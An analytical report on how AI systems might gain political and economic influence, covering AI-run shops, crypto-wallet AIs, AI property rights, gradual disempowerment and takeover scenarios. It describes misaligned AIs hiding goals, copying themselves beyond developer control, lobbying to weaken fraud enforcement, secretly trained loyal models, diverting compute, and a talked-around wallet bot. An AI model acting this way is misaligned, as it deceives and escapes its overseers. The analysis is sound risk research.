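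*The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) takes a third position and proposes treating powerful AI systems as a fourth kind of actor in society, alongside people, states and enterprises, without granting them personhood.

### AI-run shops in San Francisco and Stockholm

No known company resembles Larkfield. The nearest public trials are small shops run by Andon Labs, a startup that tests how well AI systems manage businesses. In April 2026 it opened Andon Market in San Francisco, gave an AI called Luna $100,000 and told it to make a profit. Luna, which was built on Anthropic's Claude models, chose the goods, set the prices and interviewed staff by video call.

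The shop is legally ordinary. Andon Labs owns it through a subsidiary and formally employs the workers, according to News Anyway's *Luna AI Firing Decision Exposes the Passivity Problem at AI-Run Stores* (2026). The lab's staff also review Luna's behaviour, so Luna has far more supervision than Larkfield's AI.

Luna relied on human staff even for its best-known decision, the dismissal of a worker. Stan's *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (2026) reports that Luna wrote an attendance policy and then forgot it while the worker arrived late for 17 of 23 shifts. After the lab prompted it to search its records, Luna recommended dismissal, and human staff reviewed the decision and carried it out. Luna also approved time off that left the shop with nobody to open it, according to Entrepreneur's *They Gave an AI Bot a Storefront, 3 Employees and $100,000*, and posted an employee's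 salary in a public chat channel. etailment's *KI-Agentin Luna* (2026) reports that Andon Labs had to step in several times because Luna did not reliably follow employment law. An AI with this record would be a poor judge of when a contractor may donate, but it could pay a law firm for advice.

After five months, etailment put the remaining budget at just over $60,000, and revenue and AI costs at about $20,000 each. Entrepreneur had written in August that Luna was "down $62,000", perhaps confusing the money left with the money lost. If Luna began with $100,000, etailment's figures imply that it spent about $60,000. Five months' rent at $7,500 and the AI costs would account for $57,500, leaving $2,500 for stock and the wages of three employees, so Andon Labs is probably paying some of the bills separately.

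The lab's café in Stockholm, run by an AI called Mona, has done no better. Mona first ran on Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, and it spent about $38,000 while the café took in $9,000, according to ynet's *הסיוט הגדול הגיע*. It ordered 120 eggs even though the café had no stove. The lab then switched Mona to OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which ordered less. But in November the café still served fewer than ten customers on most days, and on many days the AI cost at least as much as the café took in, as Tuutti (2026) reports in *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit*.

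Mona also ran into an obstacle that a lobbying campaign would face. Swedish businesses use BankID, a digital identity, to sign contracts and apply to public authorities. BankID is linked to a personal identity number, which an AI cannot obtain, so a human has to act for it.

Both trials test commercial skill harder than Larkfield would, since a software company doesn't have to order bread or pay rent on a shopping street, but they test independence less, because the lab covers the losses and corrects the mistakes. Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of Andon Labs, says that more ruthless models made more money in tests, so Luna's kindness to its staff doesn't show how a profitable AI manager would behave.

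### AI systems with cryptocurrency wallets

A cryptocurrency wallet avoids the identity problem, because whoever holds its secret key can spend the money without opening a bank account. In 2024 Marc Andreessen, later a founding donor of Leading the Future, sent $50,000 in bitcoin to Truth Terminal, a chatbot that posted on social media. The bot's followers promoted a joke cryptocurrency, and the holdings associated with the bot were soon worth more than $1 million. Its developer, Andy Ayrey, still supervised the bot and its money, so the case was closer to Ana's arrangement than to an AI with its own fortune.

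Freysa, another experiment that year, had more direct control of a wallet. Its makers instructed it never to release the money and charged people to try to persuade it. On the 482nd attempt, somebody convinced it that its transfer function was for receiving payments, and it sent him about $47,000. Wall Street Journal reporters talked an AI-run vending machine into giving away its stock, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026). An AI with a political budget would attract people with much more experience in soliciting money.

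An AI could not lawfully donate just because it controlled a secure crypto wallet. Political committees may accept cryptocurrency, but they have to record who gave it, and a lobbying firm has to name a client that is a person or an organisation. If the AI paid Carla to donate in her own name, she might argue that she had not hidden another "person" behind the donation, because an AI is not a person. A prosecutor would then try to show that the money belonged to whoever had set up the AI.

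## Would a misaligned AI seek influence this way, and would it work?

An AI with a cryptocurrency wallet, or with owners who sign whatever it gives them, could spend money on politics, but political influence would help it only if governments can advance or obstruct its goals. A capable AI might prefer to steal what it needs, escape its developers' control or just carry on working. Writers on AI risk disagree about which of these a misaligned AI would choose, and much of the disagreement is about how much it could achieve through lawful trade.

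### Matthew Barnett's case for letting AI systems trade

Matthew Barnett (not Peter Barnett, who wrote *The Closing Window*) expects AI systems with goals of their own to appear well before any of them could take over the world. Their developers could modify them or switch them off at any time, so these systems would have reason to hide their goals and seek more freedom, either by copying themselves onto computers their developers don't control or by persuading people to let them do more.

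Matthew Barnett thinks governments should let AI systems own property, make contracts and bring legal claims. His example is an AI of roughly human ability that wants as many paperclips as possible. If it turns to theft or fraud, people may catch it and shut it down, and then it gets no more paperclips. If it can own property, it can earn money and buy them openly instead. The argument does not require the AI to care about people. Barnett draws on *AI Rights for Human Safety*, by Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein, two of the three scholars who later proposed the A-corp.

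How well trade works as an alternative to takeover depends on how much the AI wants. Suppose it would get everything it wants if it seized power and nothing if it failed. An AI that would be content with a warehouse of paperclips might get 95 per cent of what it wants through trade, so it should attempt a takeover only if the chance of success is above 95 per cent. An AI that wants to turn most of the planet into paperclips might get only 0.01 per cent of what it wants through trade, so a 0.02 per cent chance of a successful takeover would look attractive. *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* points out that the classic arguments for AI risk assume that takeover would be very easy. If it isn't, the choice is much more complicated.

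Matthew Barnett sees no sharp break between AI systems earning a little and owning a great deal. He argues that they might come to own nearly all the world's wealth through trade, and that taking the rest by force could cost more than it was worth. Critics answer that people would still occupy land and use materials that the AI systems wanted, so the AI systems would gain much more by removing people than those people's property was worth.

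Another critic doubts that legal rights would make an AI honest. An AI that wants paperclips can get some without owning property and more if it can own property, but it might do better still by also secretly starting a pandemic, since AI systems don't get sick. The critic argues that wherever the law draws the line, some AI will gain by crossing it unseen. Matthew Barnett replies that governments can draw the line so that most AI systems do better by staying within it, as most people do. He cites the political scientist James Fearon, who argued in 1995 that rational opponents go to war because bargaining fails, and that differing values alone don't explain it. The critic answers that if an AI could threaten a pandemic, the bargain would be extortion, and the AI could demand more the next day.

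Neither side says much about lobbying, which is lawful and can change the law. Suppose a fraud would earn an AI $100 million if it escaped conviction, but a conviction would instead cost it a business worth $150 million. If the chance of conviction is 50 per cent, the fraud loses $25 million on average. If the AI's company then helps persuade legislators to cut the budget of the agency that investigates fraud, and the chance falls to 20 per cent, the same fraud gains $50 million on average. Legal rights might reduce theft at first, but they also give an AI the means to weaken the enforcement that made theft unattractive.

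### Katja Grace's comparison with corporations

Katja Grace, who founded the research group AI Impacts, wrote a 2022 essay against the standard argument for AI catastrophe, in which she restated the argument with corporations in place of AI systems. Corporations pursue goals, can do things no individual can, and don't aim at human welfare as such, so by the same logic they should have brought disaster. They do cause real harm, but few people expect them to end human life. Anyone who makes the argument about AI therefore has to explain how AI differs from corporations.

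Grace herself considers that corporations might differ from AIs because they consist of people, who can hold them back, and because they may not be clever or coherent enough to pursue a goal to the end. The first difference matters most for political influence. Nishad Singh testified against Sam Bankman-Fried, and some Boeing staff raised concerns about MCAS. A company with three employees and an AI in charge would have far fewer people who could object, resign or testify.

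The history of companies is also less reassuring than the comparison suggests, because the East India Company did take over a country. The British state could eventually replace the company by employing its soldiers and officials, but a government taking over an AI-run company would have to trust the AI or find someone else who knew how to run it.

### Economic power that turns political without a plot

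*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that companies and governments have mostly served people tolerably well because people steer them on purpose, by voting and choosing what to buy, and because institutions depend on people's work and spending. About 60 per cent of American national income has gone to pay for labour for over a century, and consumer spending is about 70 per cent of the economy. A company that ruined its workers and customers would ruin itself, and a government needs taxpayers, soldiers and clerks. If AI systems do most of the work, that dependence disappears, leaving only deliberate pressure such as votes and boycotts to keep institutions serving people.

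Companies then turn money into political power through ordinary business decisions. A company that profits from replacing workers with AI will press for policies that make this easier, and if it gets them, it will have more money to press for others. Kulveit and colleagues point to the tobacco industry, which for decades used its wealth to influence government policy and public attitudes to smoking. They stress that this can happen without any AI system planning it. Companies that keep strict human control of their decisions may lose business to those that let AI systems decide, so even reluctant managers will hand over more decisions.

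Their other example is the rentier state, a country whose government lives on income such as oil revenue. It needs little tax from its citizens, so it has less reason to listen to them, and it can use the money to keep the army and the elite loyal. A government that lived on taxes from AI companies could treat its citizens the same way.

Suppose a government collects $5 trillion a year, $250 billion of it from AI companies. If the companies threatened to move a fifth of their business abroad, the government would risk losing $50 billion, or 1 per cent of its revenue. If they paid $4 trillion of the same total, it would risk losing $800 billion, or 16 per cent. Ministers would then take the companies' calls even if nobody had made a donation. Illicit wealth can't easily buy this sort of influence, because a thief who paid tax on it would have to explain where it came from.

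Neither example is conclusive. The tobacco companies eventually lost much of what they had gained, after researchers, juries and voters turned against them. Norway has remained a democracy despite its large oil income, probably because its institutions were strong before it found oil. Kulveit and colleagues could reply that in both cases people still did the work and held the offices, a condition they expect to disappear. Nobody can test that yet, but they suggest tracking indicators such as AI's share of the economy and the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI systems mainly make.

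A misaligned AI that wanted influence would benefit from gradual disempowerment, because it could get much of what it wanted by going along with what companies were already doing. It would risk a conspiracy only if it wanted something companies didn't.

### What buys influence in the published scenarios

Donations play almost no part in step-by-step accounts of AI takeover. *Tales of Takeover in CCF World*, a post by Scott Alexander on his blog Astral Codex Ten, is based on Tom Davidson's compute-centric framework (CCF), a forecast in which AI improves quickly but without sudden jumps. In that world, people hand over large parts of the economy to millions of AI assistants.

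One of Alexander's scenarios is close to what Matthew Barnett hopes for. The AI systems are slightly misaligned, but their goals differ enough that they find it useful to keep something like capitalism and democracy. They earn money lawfully, perhaps becoming richer than people, and obey shared laws. They probably don't get one vote each, because anyone could create 100 million of them to win a close election. Alexander compares humans in this future to Native Americans today, who are often poor and have little power but live under the same laws as everyone else. Daniel Kokotajlo, then at OpenAI, gave something like this about a 5 per cent chance of working.

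One reason for the low figure is that AI systems might not need laws to deal with each other. Kokotajlo imagines that every copy of a company's model would share roughly the same values, so a few large groups could make treaties among themselves and leave people out. This also weakens Grace's comparison. Thousands of corporations with different owners get in each other's way, as the banks did when the cryptocurrency industry wanted the Clarity Act, but they might not if copies of one model ran many of them.

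In these scenarios, AI gains power because people depend on it. Each country gives AI systems more control of its economy, and perhaps its army, for fear of falling behind its rivals. Alexander compares this to Native American leaders who invited the British to help them in a civil war. The other side then had to invite the French. The conspirator who helped Clive in Bengal made a similar bargain.

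Alexander also describes an alternative to seeking influence, in which a government or company offers a reward, such as a data centre of its own with free electricity, to any AI that admits to being misaligned. An AI with little hope of taking over might accept, and researchers could learn from it what had gone wrong. Kokotajlo mainly worries that people would break the promise, since an AI has no legal rights and could not enforce the deal. The risk of broken promises is also a reason for a cautious AI to want political influence. The East India Company kept paying for new charters partly because kings and parliaments broke their promises to it.

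AI Futures Project's *How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world* describes how a person might use AI to gain power. The chief executive of the leading AI company has an AI secretly train the company's later models to be loyal to him. In early 2028 those models and the committee that oversees them lobby the US government to combine all American computing power in one project, arguing that China is catching up. The president uses the Defense Production Act to shut down rival projects and give the company their computers. The AI then writes better speeches for the chief executive and his allies than for his rivals, and promotes flattering stories about him on social media. A politician close to him wins the presidency that year and makes him a special adviser.

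The scenario's chief executive needs the money to build a company the government can't do without, not to buy officials. The company's relationship with the government resembles SpaceX's with the Pentagon, with propaganda added. But events in 2026 differed from the scenario in one important way. Hegseth raised the Defense Production Act as a threat against a leading AI company. A government can use that law to strengthen a company or to take control of it, so a company that asks for help under the act may lose control to the government instead.

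Members of the AI Futures Project put the chance that a chief executive becomes dictator in this way at between 2 and 20 per cent, assuming that AI systems don't take over themselves. The group's earlier scenario, *AI 2027*, has two endings. In one, misaligned AI systems are beyond anyone's control, and in the other, the government partly nationalises AI and a small committee shares control. The group also notes that an AI using the chief executive and planning to turn on him later would look much the same from outside as a loyal one.

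A commenter on a forum version of *How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world* doubts that quiet manipulation of social media would achieve so much. The commenter guesses, with little confidence, that it could multiply the odds of success by ten at most, for example from one in a thousand to about one in a hundred. Another critic asked how an AI that can nudge large groups of people could make a particular person do a particular thing. Lobbying depends on influencing particular people, because a committee chairman is one person with his own interests.

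### Persuasion, and what it adds to lobbying

AI systems are already very good at persuading ordinary people. Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, a preprint from the UK's AI Security Institute and Oxford, found that AI was more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money. AI is also cheaper than canvassers and can run continuously, so a campaign could reach far more voters for the same money.

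This evidence is more relevant to voters than to officials, because people in an experiment have agreed to listen, while a stranger can usually get only an aide's attention in a congressional office. Kalla and Broockman found that describing visitors as donors made meetings with senior people much more likely. Even excellent arguments from an AI could go unread until somebody gave it access. A legislator also has to consider the party, the next election and other lobbyists, besides the argument itself.

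Kang's formula for the energy industry, in which the effect of lobbying rises with spending to the power 0.29, suggests what better lobbying might be worth. Suppose AI made every dollar do the work of ten. The effect would then be multiplied by

10^0.29 ≈ 1.95,

so a $3 million campaign that raised a bill's chances by 0.05 percentage points would raise them by about 0.1. That is worth having when the bill is worth $500 million, but it would not let anyone dictate to Congress. Kang studied human lobbyists, and an AI might find methods that his formula doesn't describe. If opponents use AI too, part of the advantage cancels out.

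AI could help more with the written side of lobbying. Small groups often can't afford to write detailed comments on agencies' proposed rules. An AI could write a well-argued comment on every rule that affected it, at almost no cost. It could also send thousands of versions under different names, but an agency has to respond to the arguments in comments, however many it receives, and the forgeries might be exposed. An AI-run company could also lawfully give grants to sympathetic charities, as the companies studied by Bertrand and colleagues did, and offer to draft the charities' comments.

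### AI systems that play down their makers' controversies

An AI can also influence opinion through its ordinary answers, without spending anything on politics. In *Corporate Loyalty*, Finke and Casper (2026) tested whether AI models discuss bad news about their own makers more favourably than bad news about other companies. They collected 206 negative stories about seven AI companies and asked 21 models from those companies to discuss the stories, using 25 prompts. Other AI models scored the answers from 1 to 5 for how favourable their language, content and completeness were to the company in the story.

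A simple average would mislead, because some models rate everyone more favourably and some stories are worse than others. Finke and Casper therefore use a statistical model to separate out the effects of the model, the story, the prompt and the judge. This leaves each company's "partiality", which would be 1 if its models were entirely favourable to it and entirely unfavourable to everyone else. Suppose, with scores rescaled to run from 0 to 1, that xAI's models gave stories about xAI an average of 0.55 and other stories 0.50, while other companies' models gave the same two groups of stories 0.40 and 0.50. xAI's partiality would be roughly (0.55 − 0.50) − (0.40 − 0.50), or 0.15.

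| Company | Estimated partiality |
|---|---|
| xAI | 0.148 |
| DeepSeek | 0.082 |
| Anthropic | 0.047 |
| OpenAI | 0.036 |
| Alibaba | 0.004 |
| Meta | −0.003 |
| Google | −0.011 |

The first four results are very unlikely to be due to chance, and the last three are indistinguishable from zero. Finke and Casper also checked whether the AI judges favoured their own makers and found no sign of it.

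For the four companies with a clear effect, the newest models were the least partial. The companies may be improving their models, or the newer models may be better at noticing a test. In at least 23 answers, two Claude models mentioned that the user might be testing them.

Finke and Casper's experiment can't show why the bias exists. A company may have trained it in deliberately, or by accident, for instance by using its employees' writing as training data. Or a model may have come to protect its maker's reputation because doing so helps protect the model. The last explanation would make this a small case of a misaligned AI seeking influence, but nothing in the results favours it over the others.

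The study also did not measure whether the answers changed anyone's opinion. The finding matters for politics because nobody could see the bias in a single conversation. Fairshake has to report its donors, and FTX's straw donations left bank records, but a slight bias across millions of answers does not appear in any filing. Finke and Casper needed thousands of scored answers to find it, and they knew which companies to look at.

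### What an AI would lack

In Stigler's account a political party needs votes and resources, and an AI, which cannot vote, has only resources to offer. A company that employs thousands of people in a congressional district gives its representative a reason to protect it, but Larkfield, with a staff of three, does not. The Mafia could deliver votes in Palermo because people there were afraid of it. An AI would have to win votes by persuasion, which is slower and which its opponents could also use.

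Candidates would also find its money less welcome if it went to super PACs. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Tech PACs Are Closing In On The Almonds*, candidates prefer direct donations, but an individual can give a candidate only $7,000 for the primary and general elections together. To provide $1 million in direct donations, an AI would need at least 143 people to give the maximum. Organisations with many committed members can find them, but an AI with a fortune and no members would have to persuade that many people to give their own money, or else pay straw donors.

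Every paid helper is a possible witness. If each of 143 straw donors had an independent 1 per cent chance of going to the authorities, the chance that at least one would is 1 − 0.99^143, or about 76 per cent. One witness who knows the whole arrangement is enough to expose a scheme, as Santiago Medina did when he, as treasurer, described how the Cali cartel financed Samper's campaign. An AI could hide the purpose of the work from its helpers, but that would make them less useful as advocates.

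Public hostility would also be a problem. In 2026 voters distrusted the AI industry even though people ran its companies, and they would probably distrust an openly AI-run donor more. An AI that hid its role would avoid this until somebody found out, but the discovery could ruin both the donor and the candidate.

It would also be competing with other interests for the same officials. An AI that wanted something unusual, such as the right to own property in its own name, would need new laws, and several states have already moved in the opposite direction. Persuading governments to leave AI alone would be much easier, because technology companies are already asking for that and blocking a law takes fewer allies than passing one.

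### Owning a fortune and steering one

Most of these obstacles apply to an AI that owns wealth or is the real owner behind a company, and fewer apply to an AI that steers a company owned by people.

| | AI that owns its wealth | AI that steers a human-owned company |
|---|---|---|
| Change in the law | Needed, unless it uses nominees or companies that own each other | Not needed |
| Money available for politics | What the AI has earned | Whatever the owners approve |
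| Who could stop it | A court or prosecutor | The owners, by replacing it |
| What a super PAC's report would show | An unfamiliar company or a nominee | A well-known company |

Matthew Barnett's proposal concerns the first kind. It might make the AI's political activity easier to monitor, since an AI with property in its own name could appear in disclosure reports under that name. The proposal would do nothing about the second kind, which exerts influence through a company that officials already accept.

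The amounts could also be larger. Larkfield's $2 million would be a big gift for such a company, but Nvidia spent three times as much on lobbying in 2025. Suppose a company of that size let an AI draft its list of priorities for Washington. The AI could move one item from tenth place to third, and the lobbyists would then push for it in good faith. If hundreds of companies used the same model, the same small change might appear on all their lists, and officials would think a whole industry had reached the same view independently.

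This kind of influence works only if the company's owners go along with it. They will probably refuse a proposal that plainly costs the company money, and they can ask another company's AI for a second opinion. They can also dismiss the AI without a trial. Kulveit and colleagues expect competition to weaken these checks, because owners who review every decision act more slowly than owners who don't.

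### Can market prices hold such an AI back?

Economists have begun to ask whether the market itself would discipline an AI that misuses its owner's resources. Pinter (2026), in *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline*, written at the Bank for International Settlements, models companies that hand their computing capacity to an AI. The AI uses part of the capacity for the company's work and diverts the rest to a task of its own, such as getting a high score on a test without solving the problem. The owner knows what the AI values but can't control how it divides the capacity. The AI chooses the amount to divert, *b*, that makes this sum as large as possible:

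*m* × (profit from the remaining capacity) + ψ log(1 + *b*/*b*₀).

The first part is the profit the company expects to keep, and the second is the AI's reward from its own task. The weight ψ measures how much the AI cares about that task, and *b*₀ determines how quickly the reward for further diversion shrinks. The term *m* is the share of profit left after allowing for a possible disaster that would hit every company. As AI systems across the economy divert more capacity, the disaster becomes more likely and *m* shrinks.

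When AI systems everywhere divert computing capacity, companies can produce less and want fewer workers, so wages fall. Lower wages make each remaining unit of useful computing more profitable, which gives an AI that cares at all about profit more reason to use it for honest work. The risk of disaster has the opposite effect because it reduces the profit the AI can expect from honest work but not its reward for the unauthorised task.

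In Pinter's numerical illustration, the same economy can settle into three different states, with AI systems diverting about 3, 35 or 87 per cent of capacity. By the model's formulas, the chance of disaster is about 14 per cent in the first state and 99 per cent in the last, where output is also a third lower even before any disaster. Which state the economy reaches depends on what the AIs expect of each other. If each AI expects the others to divert a great deal, honest work seems hardly worth doing, and they all do the same.

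The weight ψ in that illustration is 0.023. At 0.020 or below, the economy can settle with no diversion, so an AI can have a misaligned goal and not act on it. Above about 0.027, only the state with high diversion remains. Pinter chose the numbers to show that several outcomes are possible, so they are not a forecast. He also asked leading AI models for realistic values, and their central answers implied a single state with little diversion. That is weak evidence because the models were in effect estimating how far systems like themselves could be trusted. Pinter treats the exercise as exploratory.

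Pinter's model can be applied to an AI that diverts its company's resources to its own political goals, though the model is not about politics. Prices would restrain such an AI much less than they do in the model, where diversion uses up capacity that would have earned money. Political work uses very little capacity, and writing to every congressional office would take a tiny part of a large company's computing. Lobbying can also raise the company's profit, in which case the AI's concern for profit would no longer hold it back.

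Owners can pay to check what their AI systems do. Pinter finds that if every company spends more on checking, wages rise, which makes honest work less profitable and cancels part of the benefit. Moving a little money from new computing capacity into checking can still leave people better off. But political work is harder to check than software. An owner would have to compare what the AI lobbied for with what the company needed, and at almost any technology company a request for lighter oversight of AI would seem to match the company's needs.
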